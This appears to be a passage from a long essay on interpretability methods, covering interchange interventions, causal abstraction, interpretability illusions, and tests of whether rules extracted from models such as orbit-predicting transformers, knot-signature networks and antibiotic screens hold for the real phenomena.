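1. Run the network on a *source* input and record the value in the part that, according to the claim, holds a certain variable.
2. Run the network on a *base* input, but put the recorded value into that part before the later steps.
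3. Make the same swap in the algorithm to get a predicted output.
4. Check whether the network's output matches the prediction.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the algorithm (a + b) + c as an example. The algorithm gives 6 for the base input 1, 2, 3 and 15 for the source input 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base's intermediate sum, 1 + 2 = 3, with the source's, 4 + 5 = 9, and then adding the base's 3 gives a prediction of 12.

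Two very small networks each add two units to get the output. The claim is that unit 1 holds a + b.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output for the base after swapping unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | c | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a | b + c | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If a, b and c are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. The claim scores 100% on the network that computes a + b, but only 10% on the other network, because there the outputs match only when b is the same in both inputs.

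Even a unit with no effect on the output would score 6.7%, which is how often two random pairs of digits have the same sum. When the output is yes or no, a swap with no effect can match about half the time, so a score of 60% would mean little.

Swapping a value is a stricter test than reading it. Suppose the network that computes b + c has a spare unit that holds a + b but doesn't connect to the output. A *probe*, a small model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, would find a + b in that unit, but swapping the unit's value wouldn't change the output. Geiger and colleagues make the same objection to probes, and it also applies to the tools in the CHIVE study, which could read activations but not change them.

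### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a matching intervention on the network with the same effect. For the sum, this means that

algorithm(base, with a + b from source) = network(base, with L from source)

for every base and source, where L is the part of the network that holds a + b. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since we can look up every weight. What we lack is a simpler account that stays faithful to them. They build on Woodward's view of causal explanation, and networks suit it unusually well because a researcher can set any unit to an exact value, which nobody can do with an economy or a brain.

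The definition also covers changes that should make no difference. If L holds only a + b, then copying it from 4, 5, 0 must have the same effect as copying it from 4, 5, 6. Checking this is a perturbation test inside the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a similar method, causal scrubbing, which tests explanations by resampling internal values in ways that should preserve the model's behaviour.

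Geiger and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread." A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test cases right, and an older type of network got 46%. They searched each network for parts that held the logical relation between matching phrases. The BERT network partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm, but they found no sign that the older network did.

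Passing such a test makes the algorithm true of the network, not of the phenomenon.

### Searching for directions

Networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose a network's two units and its output are:

- u = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c
- v = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c
- output = 0.2u + 1.4v, which works out to a + b + c

For the base 1, 2, 3, u is 0.6 and v is 4.2. Swapping in u from the source 4, 5, 6 gives an output of 6.6, and swapping in v gives 14.4. Neither output is 12, but the network does represent a + b, because 0.8u + 0.6v equals it exactly. The source's a + b is 6 higher than the base's, so the correct swap adds 6 × 0.8 to u and 6 × 0.6 to v. Then u is 5.4 and v is 7.8, and the output is 1.08 + 10.92 = 12.

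*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds such directions automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions for each variable. A program then rotates the layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated values, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It repeatedly adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that more outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The search starts from a variable that someone has named, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that can depend on the training seed.

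One of their networks decided, for four objects, whether (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They tested the claim that it works out each equality first. In a version with 16 units per layer, the best rotation scored 100% in layer 1, 57% in layer 2 and 50%, no better than chance, in layer 3. A search through groups of individual units reached only 60% in layer 1.

These figures are training scores, and the best of three attempts, so they are probably too high.

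### Several algorithms can fit one network

Suppose a network stores a, b and c in three units and adds them at the output. Replacing the values of a and b together with those from another input always gives the result that (a + b) + c predicts. Doing the same with b and c always gives the result that a + (b + c) predicts. Both algorithms score 100%, although the network never computes either intermediate sum.

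*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a general result by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that one algorithm can match several circuits (the parts of a network that produce a behaviour), and one circuit can match several algorithms. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits, so researchers should also test alternatives.

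Swapping smaller parts of the network can sometimes narrow the choice. In the three-unit network, swapping only the unit for a changes the output from 6 to 9, as if only a had changed. So a and b are still separate there, whereas this swap isn't possible in a network with one unit for a + b.

Geiger and Wu's team checked for this by running a second search within the directions they had found. In the equality network, they found no part that carried the identity of the first object, so the network seemed to store the equality itself. They also studied a BERT model that judges, for example, whether being in a taxi implies being in a car. The directions for the relation between the two words scored 100%. But the second search found the identity of an individual word within those directions, with a score of 97% or 98%, so they stored the two words separately rather than the relation between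 them.

I would not call the first explanation of the BERT model false, since it correctly predicted the swaps it covered.

 It was too coarse to show how the model stores what it needs.

### When the map does the work

A rotation is one kind of map between a network's units and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

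1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

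The addition example shows roughly why. Each of the 1,000 inputs produces a different pattern of activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from the pattern and compute a + b itself. After a swap, the map can produce a pattern that makes the network output the predicted answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct, because the map carries out the algorithm.

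Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for real networks, though they accept that the second and third can fail. In their experiments, the maps succeeded even without the fifth. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained models with random weights.

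Limiting the search to linear maps, such as rotations, prevents this kind of lookup. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% from the start. In the equality network, linear maps did worse in the deepest layer, as in the 2023 study, but flexible maps did well in every layer.

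The drawback of a linear search is that it can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store variables this way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility in the search is too much. They lean towards the linear result for Pythia but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. Interpreting a linear score therefore depends on an assumption about how the network stores information, and the score can't be used to test that assumption.

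### Swaps that use an idle pathway

Even a rotation can make a false claim look true. Suppose a network computes b + c and then adds a, but also has two extra units. The idle unit holds 2(a + b) and has no connection to the output. The dormant unit is 0 for every input, but the network would add any nonzero value it held to the output. The table shows a swap along the direction halfway between these two units.

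| | a | b + c | Idle unit | Dormant unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Source 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 15 |
| Base after the swap | 1 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The idle unit differs by 12 between the two inputs. The swap moves both units by half of that, 6, so the dormant unit adds 6 to the output. The output then matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, so the false claim scores 100%.

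Makelov and colleagues (2023) called this an interpretability illusion, because the swap opens a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a swap can involve idle directions without being misleading. For example, a network might hold a + b in two units but connect only one of them to the output. A direction halfway between the two is partly idle, yet swapping along it changes a sum the network uses.

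Each point is right about its own case, and swapping the units separately can tell the two cases apart. In Wu's kind of network, swapping only the connected unit still gives 12. In the network with the dormant unit, swapping either extra unit alone leaves the output at 6. Telling the cases apart is harder in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which directions are idle.

Another warning sign is that the dormant unit has a value of 6 after the swap, although it is always 0 in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with internal states like this, which interventions create but ordinary inputs don't. But a misleading swap can also produce a state that the network reaches with other inputs, so checking for unusual states won't catch every case.

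### A nonsense rule and a plausible one

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that the problem can arise without idle or dormant units. It requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. If the groups are compact and far enough apart, some linear map will link the two directions and pass every swap test, even if the network never connects them. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

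They tested this with a deliberately false rule about a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. According to the rule, the model uses a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The model follows normal English grammar, so there is no reason to expect it to contain such a step. A rotation alone had some effect. When the researchers also allowed a linear change to two of the rotated coordinates, swaps strongly controlled the verb.

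The same method supported a much more believable rule, that Llama 3.1 8B adds column by column and carries the one. The model gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Under this rule, if the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has nothing to carry, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in this model, but the slightly more flexible map found one.

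Two further checks suggest that the model doesn't use the variable the researchers found. First, they moved activations around the two-dimensional plane they had identified with the map. Sums with and without a carry were separated in one direction, but the model's answer changed in a perpendicular direction. When they repeated this for a true rule of English, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the two directions lined up.

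They also removed the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. If Llama needed the plane to carry, it should have made many more mistakes, since 45% of pairs of final digits produce a carry. This is good evidence that Llama doesn't need that plane to carry, but it could still have a carry step somewhere else.

### When other parts compensate

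A network may have used something even if removing it barely lowers accuracy. Sutter and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) and by Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggesting that language models can compensate for missing components. They therefore treat the small drop in accuracy as strong evidence rather than proof.

Suppose two units both hold a + b, and the network adds c to whichever is larger. Setting either unit alone to 0 does not change the output, just as deleting one of two sufficient symptoms did not change the diagnosis of migraine.

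A backup unit can also distort the results of swaps. Copying one unit's value from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted. The reverse copy should give 3 + 6 = 9, but the other unit still holds 9, so the output stays at 15. Over all pairs of inputs, the unit scores only about 53%, although it does hold a + b. Swapping both units together scores 100%. A low score can mean that the researcher has changed too little of the network.

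### Controls

A *random-network baseline* repeats the whole search on a network of the same size with random weights. If a rule scores 95% on the trained network and 93% on the random one, most of the score comes from the search. Geiger and Wu's team ran this baseline with rotations on the equality task. Small random networks stayed near 50%, but scores rose when the layers were far larger than the 16-number input. The team took these results as a sign that the search can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. That conclusion seems fair for the small networks, but the rising scores are a reason to run the baseline at full size.

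Random networks are a less useful control for the problem in *Parasite Features*, because training can create both of the directions that a misleading map links. A better control is to search the same trained network for a nonsense rule, such as the one about women and plural verbs. If the nonsense rule scores as well as the serious one, the score is not good evidence for either.

Researchers should also fix the type of map, the layer and the number of directions before they see any scores. Otherwise they can keep making the map more flexible until the rule passes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which argues that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, limits its search to a small set of perpendicular directions. The exact limit matters because, in the experiment on carrying, rotations failed but a small extension of them passed.

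Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorized its training examples. In the 2025 experiments with Pythia, flexible maps did well on new sentences but scored poorly when those sentences contained names absent from training. Holding out whole groups, such as all the sentences with certain names or all the patients from one hospital, is a harder test than holding out random examples. But the misleading maps in *Parasite Features* also worked on held-out data, so testing on new inputs doesn't replace the other controls.

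An average score can hide where a rule fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) checks each pair of inputs and looks for groups within which every swap works. For example, if a network follows the algorithm only when both inputs belong to a certain 80% of cases, the overall score is 64%, even though the rule is fully accurate within that 80%.

Researchers can also try a method on networks whose algorithms they already know. Sun and Toneva did this with a test of whether two networks work in the same way, which doesn't require anyone to name the algorithm. Their program makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score is

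congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s counts how often a network is closer to its own variant. If the two networks work alike, this should happen about half the time, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If it happens every time, s is 2n and the score is 0.

In one study, researchers wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity, while the average congruity between sorting and counting networks was 0.01.

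On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the average was 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that examined the circuits directly. But Sun and Toneva used those same studies to decide which parts of the language models they could safely change. If a part seemed irrelevant only because another part compensated for it, some of their variants may not have worked the same way as the original.

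## Testing the rule on the phenomenon itself

Oh and Jin argue that a rule that is true of a model isn't necessarily true of the world, no matter how accurate the model is or how faithful the explanation.

### The missing premise

Their argument concerns claims about structure, meaning the causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation of the phenomenon. Checks of a model's accuracy and of an explanation's fidelity use no information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so two models could pass both checks perfectly even if only one works the way the phenomenon does.

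Suppose the gut absorbs half of a swallowed drug and the liver then destroys a fifth of that half, so 40% of the dose reaches the rest of the body. One network multiplies the dose by 0.5 and then by 0.8, while another multiplies it by 0.8 and then by 0.5. Both predict the same amount for every dose, such as 40 mg for a dose of 100 mg. In the second network, a fifth of the dose disappears in the first step and half of the rest in the second. A researcher who took this accurate description of the network as a description of the body would expect 80 mg to reach the liver, when the real amount is 50 mg.

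A researcher with the first network would get the right answer, but Oh and Jin would call that luck. Her evidence is a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation, and a researcher with the second network has equally good evidence. To justify her belief, she needs the further premise that her model shares its structure with the phenomenon. No further work on the network would help to establish that premise, but a blood sample from the vein between the gut and the liver would.

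The argument is convincing for claims about intermediate steps but less clear for claims about inputs, such as "doubling the dose doubles the amount in the blood", which Oh and Jin's definition also counts as claims about structure. If researchers set the doses themselves and the model predicted every result, a faithful account of how its output depends on the dose would also describe how changing the dose affects the amount in the blood. If doctors had instead chosen lower doses for patients with weak livers, the same accuracy would not support that conclusion. Oh and Jin could reply that setting the doses is an intervention on the phenomenon, which they count as outside evidence. That is fair, but the size of the gap then depends on how people tested the model's accuracy.

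### Replies to the argument

A *reliabilist* holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Oh and Jin discuss Juan Durán's version of this view, on which an accurate model can justify some beliefs even if it doesn't share the phenomenon's structure. They accept this for predictions, such as a doctor's belief that about 40 mg will reach the patient's blood, even if the doctor doesn't know why. But they deny it for beliefs about mechanisms.

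A reliabilist could further argue that if explanations of accurate models usually described real mechanisms, believing them would be a reliable process, and a researcher who did so would not just be lucky. The argument does not rule this out. However, finding out how often such explanations are right would require checking many of them against the phenomena they describe, so this reply also depends on evidence from outside the model.

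Another reply is to build the body's structure into the network. If researchers forced a network to have one stage for the gut and a second for the liver, a faithful explanation would describe stages that exist in the body. Oh and Jin agree, but point out that the researchers supplied this information when they designed the network. The network could also still calculate what happens in the gut in a way that has nothing to do with how guts work, so the original problem would return at that level.

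Oh and Jin still think that explanations of models are useful to science. They distinguish between how a phenomenon could possibly work and how it actually works, and they accept that a model can suggest the first. But they want something outside the model to show that the suggestion deserves attention, such as existing theory, similar findings in systems that people already understand, or the possibility of testing it. The possibility of testing is easy to show, so this requirement is weak. They leave open what evidence would be enough for a claim about how a phenomenon actually works.

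### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted the planets' positions very well but didn't explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The force F between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, m₁ and m₂, divided by the square of the distance r between them.

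Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

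The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also ran a larger test:

1. Fine-tune the network on the forces in 9,000 simulated systems with two bodies, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems.
2. Have it predict the force at other points in the test systems.
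3. Draw 1,000 of these points at random and run a *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short equation that fits the predictions, using only m₁, m₂ and r.
4. Repeat the third step until there are five equations.

Newton's law never appeared.

| Sample | Equation for the force, up to a constant factor | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
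| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₁ and r |

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple program that had access to the true state of each system, including the masses. The program predicted each force from the two most similar examples it had been given. Symbolic regression on these predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

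### What the five equations show

The equations are very different from Newton's law. For example, the cosine of a cosine is always between 0.54 and 1, so under the second equation, no force can be twice as strong as another. In the simulations, the average size of an orbit ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the distance between the Earth and the sun. By Newton's law, that difference alone changes the force by a factor of 140², or 19,600.

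It is less clear that the network used five different laws. Vafa and colleagues call the samples "galaxies" and conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each. But the samples were random draws from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If the network had learned one complicated function that no short equation fits well, the search could have settled on a different bad equation for each sample. The control doesn't exclude this, because a short equation fits the control's predictions almost perfectly. The five equations are learned rules about the network, and the differences between them cast doubt on whether they describe it accurately. Testing each equation on the network's predictions for the other four samples would be a useful check.

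The control also had information that the network largely lacked. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects a light planet's path around a heavy star, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly and is also harder to move. The simulated planets were hundreds or millions of times lighter than their stars, so their orbits revealed almost nothing about their masses. The two known forces from each test system could help the network only if it recognised the system when it appeared again.

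Two other results avoid this problem. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which made the planet's mass irrelevant, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion of both bodies does reveal the masses. The resulting equation, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong. The problem therefore doesn't overturn the main conclusion that learning to predict orbits didn't lead these networks to Newton's law when they had to predict forces.

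A more general test gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small datasets, each for predicting a different made-up quantity that was a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. If the network had learned to represent these properties, it should have made similar predictions for situations where the properties were similar. Instead, it often made different predictions for nearly identical situations and similar predictions for very different ones.

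Networks trained on the board game Othello suggest what a model may learn instead. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned some of these networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The reconstructed board was often wrong but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This is consistent with the networks' original training, which only required them to predict the next move.

### Ellipses or forces

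In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear equation to predict positions from the codes, R² was only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network will struggle to work out distances, and therefore forces.

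They trained new networks on plain coordinates instead, adding noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. Then they varied how many past positions each network could use. To find out what a network had learned, they checked how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from its activations.

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
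|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Two positions are too few for that, but enough to use Newton's method. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt is a short time step, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²

A planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where its speed and acceleration are also 1, and the time step is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. Without the acceleration, the formula gives (1.0199, 0.1987) for the next position, which is too far from the sun. The acceleration points towards the sun, so it subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

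The networks that could use more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise. Someone who chose a network by its accuracy would therefore reject the one that represented forces best. This strongly supports Oh and Jin's claim that better prediction doesn't bring a model's structure closer to the phenomenon's.

Liu and colleagues present the two-position limit as a simple assumption that makes a network learn physics instead of fitting curves. But they chose two because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions, so they supplied this part of the structure themselves. They also acknowledge that they had to know which quantities to look for. Because they only probed the activations, their results don't show that the networks use the force. Every planet in their simulation orbited the same sun, so a network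 could do well by learning how force depends on position around that sun without learning anything about mass.

Poor performance on a new task can also make a model seem to have learned less than it has. In 2024, Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best one made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real map.

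In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside that network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from its activations, with at least 90% accuracy on new routes, whether the taxi was there. Editing the activations to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination could also make the network choose the turn that reached it. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

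The illegal turns mostly happened on long, unfamiliar routes, where the network's record of its position grew weak and it confused one intersection with another. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened that record or removed the interference that caused the confusion, illegal turns became much less likely. They did not study the orbit network, so it may have no hidden version of Newton's law, but their result shows why bad force predictions alone can't prove this.

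### A conjecture about knots

Vafa and colleagues could recognise the false laws immediately because they already knew the right one. Researchers who extract a new rule from a model don't have that advantage, so they need another way to check it.

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. One invariant is the *signature*, a whole number that comes from algebra. Others, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected an undiscovered connection between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

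They trained a network to predict the signature from many geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of held-out knots, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured how sensitive the network was to each input, and three measurements stood out. These all describe the surface of a tube around the knot, which one can picture as a parallelogram with its opposite sides glued together. If complex numbers λ and μ represent the two sides, then

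slope = Re(λ/μ)

where Re means the real part. This *natural slope* is zero for a rectangle and moves away from zero as the parallelogram leans over. A linear model that used only the slope also got 78% of signatures right.

The slope is usually close to twice the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has a signature of −8 and a slope of about −18.6. The researchers conjectured that the gap depends at most on the volume. In other words, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every knot with this kind of geometry,

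|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

The conjecture held in several large datasets, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots with 80 crossings. The team then looked for counterexamples. They made about 36,000 knots by joining the ends of braids, which are bundles of strands that cross each other in a pattern. They chose patterns with long runs of the same crossing, repeated up to ten times, which random knots rarely contain. Some of these knots violated the conjecture.

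*The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper, shows why this type of knot violates the conjecture. When three strands of a suitable knot, all running in the same direction, are twisted together, each full twist changes the slope by about 3² = 9 but changes twice the signature by only 3² − 1 = 8. After 1,000 twists, the two quantities differ by about 1,000, and the gap keeps growing with more twists. The volume stays below a fixed limit throughout, so the conjecture fails for every choice of c₁ and c₂.

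The corrected version adds the *injectivity radius*, which is roughly the size of the largest ball that fits everywhere in the space around the knot, outside the tube, without running into itself:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Heavy twisting creates a very short loop in that space, which shrinks the radius and raises the limit on the right enough to allow the larger gap. The radius isn't very small for typical knots, which explains why the first conjecture did so well on them.

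The proof constructs a surface whose edge is the knot. The surface's complexity is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the radius. An older theorem calculates the signature from any such surface, and for this one it gives

2 × signature = n + 2s

where n is the even number closest to the slope. The number s comes from the surface, and its size is limited by the surface's complexity. So twice the signature can't be far from the slope unless the surface is complicated. Davies and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the injectivity radius with corrections for certain short loops.

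The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would still be true even if the sensitivity scores had completely misdescribed how the network made its predictions. The network only pointed the mathematicians towards three measurements out of many, which is the role that Oh and Jin allow.

The refuted knot conjecture also shows that a rule can pass tests on held-out data and still be false. It held in more than two million examples, but these were all either small or random, and the exceptions were neither small nor random. Davies and colleagues used the same approach on a problem about symmetry and found another conjecture, which a computer confirmed in about three million cases. They still presented it as unproved, which was sensible given how the knot conjecture failed.

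### Antibiotics from a network's explanations

Chemists can't prove that a molecule will kill bacteria, so they have to make or buy it and test it. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells, and trained networks on the results. The networks then scored about 12 million other compounds. For those predicted to be effective and safe, a program searched for the part of the molecule responsible for the high score.

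Each of these parts suggests the rule that compounds containing it tend to kill the bacterium. The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the effective ones were concentrated in groups that shared such a part. One group also worked against strains that resist common antibiotics and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

This is much better evidence than the networks' scores, because bacteria in a dish respond to the compound itself and have no connection to the training data. It supports using the rule to choose which compounds to try, but it doesn't show that the shared part kills the bacteria. Compounds with one part in common often have others in common too, and any of these could be responsible. Chemists can investigate by making pairs of molecules that differ only in the shared part, though even a small change can affect other properties, such as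 how easily the molecule enters a cell.

### When nobody can run the experiment

Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues point out in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) that experiments on a system are often too expensive or unethical. Researchers cannot warm one Earth and keep a second as a control, and it would be unethical to send asthmatic patients with pneumonia home to test the asthma rule. In such cases, scientists have to rely on observation, simulation and what they already know about the subject.

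A simulation can test a rule only against the assumptions built into the simulation. If a climate simulation already assumes that warmer air holds more water, running it can't provide independent support for that rule. It can still help predict consequences that nobody put in deliberately, such as where the extra rain would fall, if it has done well on similar questions about the real climate.

Researchers can sometimes test one link in an explanation when they can't test the whole explanation. For the asthma rule, they could use hospital admission times to check whether asthmatic patients reach intensive care sooner than others, without withholding treatment from anyone.

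### When the laboratory differs from the field

An experiment can confirm a rule under laboratory conditions that don't hold where people want to use the rule. Suppose a compound kills bacteria in a dish at 2 mg per litre, and a safe dose produces 10 mg per litre in a patient's blood. If 95% of the compound sticks to proteins in the blood and can't reach the bacteria, only 0.5 mg per litre is left to act on them, and the treatment fails.

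The rule is still true in the dish, but it is a mistake to extend it to patients without checking whether the difference matters. Tests in mice, like those of Wong and colleagues, check some of the differences at once because mice also have blood proteins and livers. However, mice process many drugs differently from humans.

Trials in people can have the same problem. If a hospital tests a rule for sending low-risk patients home, and all the volunteers have someone to look after them, the result may not apply to patients who live alone. A wider trial would help, but it would cost more and expose more people to a rule that might be wrong.

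### When a rival predicts the same result

A successful prediction supports a rule over a rival only if the rival predicted something else. Suppose one chemist thinks a compound kills bacteria by blocking a particular enzyme, and another thinks it makes holes in the cell wall. Both explanations predict dead bacteria in the dish. A better experiment would use bacteria that can live without the enzyme. If the compound kills these just as easily, the first explanation is probably wrong.

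For a single planet around an unchanging sun, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same path, so no number of observations of that planet could distinguish them. A change in the sun's mass would. If the mass suddenly doubled while a planet was moving in a circle, Newton's law predicts that the planet would swing inward to a third of its original distance, while a program that continued the old ellipse would predict the same circle as before.

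Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would work in situations unlike its training data. Doubling the sun's mass in their simulation would test this and would take only a small change. Their two-position network would probably fail, because its training data came from only one sun, so it would not have learned to double the acceleration.

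## Using the tests together

A false rule that passes one test may fail another, so it helps to run several in sequence. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a program that does this to find shortcuts in text classifiers.

### From candidate to confirmed shortcut

In the main task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on a large collection of such pairs called MNLI. Their program takes 5,000 of the training pairs and works in five steps:

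1. GPT-4o reads small batches of pairs without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and the program removes duplicates.
3. The program looks for associations between patterns and labels in 70% of the pairs, then tests them again in the other 30%.
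4. It finds pairs that contain a pattern but have a different correct label from the one the pattern usually goes with. If the model predicts the usual label too often for these pairs, the pattern goes on to the last step.
5. GPT-4o rewrites some pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. The program then measures how far the model's probability for that label falls.

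Because each pattern is a line of code, every later step tests the same rule. For example, one pattern is present if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no".

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after the second step. With three labels, that makes 516 possible associations, so some would pass by luck without a correction for their number. The program uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the average proportion of false associations among those accepted below 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values (each the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no association) from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/516, and accepts the first k associations.

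The table shows six of the ten patterns the program kept, and how much BERT's probability for the associated label fell on average after the edits.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
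| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | BERT |
| One sentence has a word like "always", the other a word like "never" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

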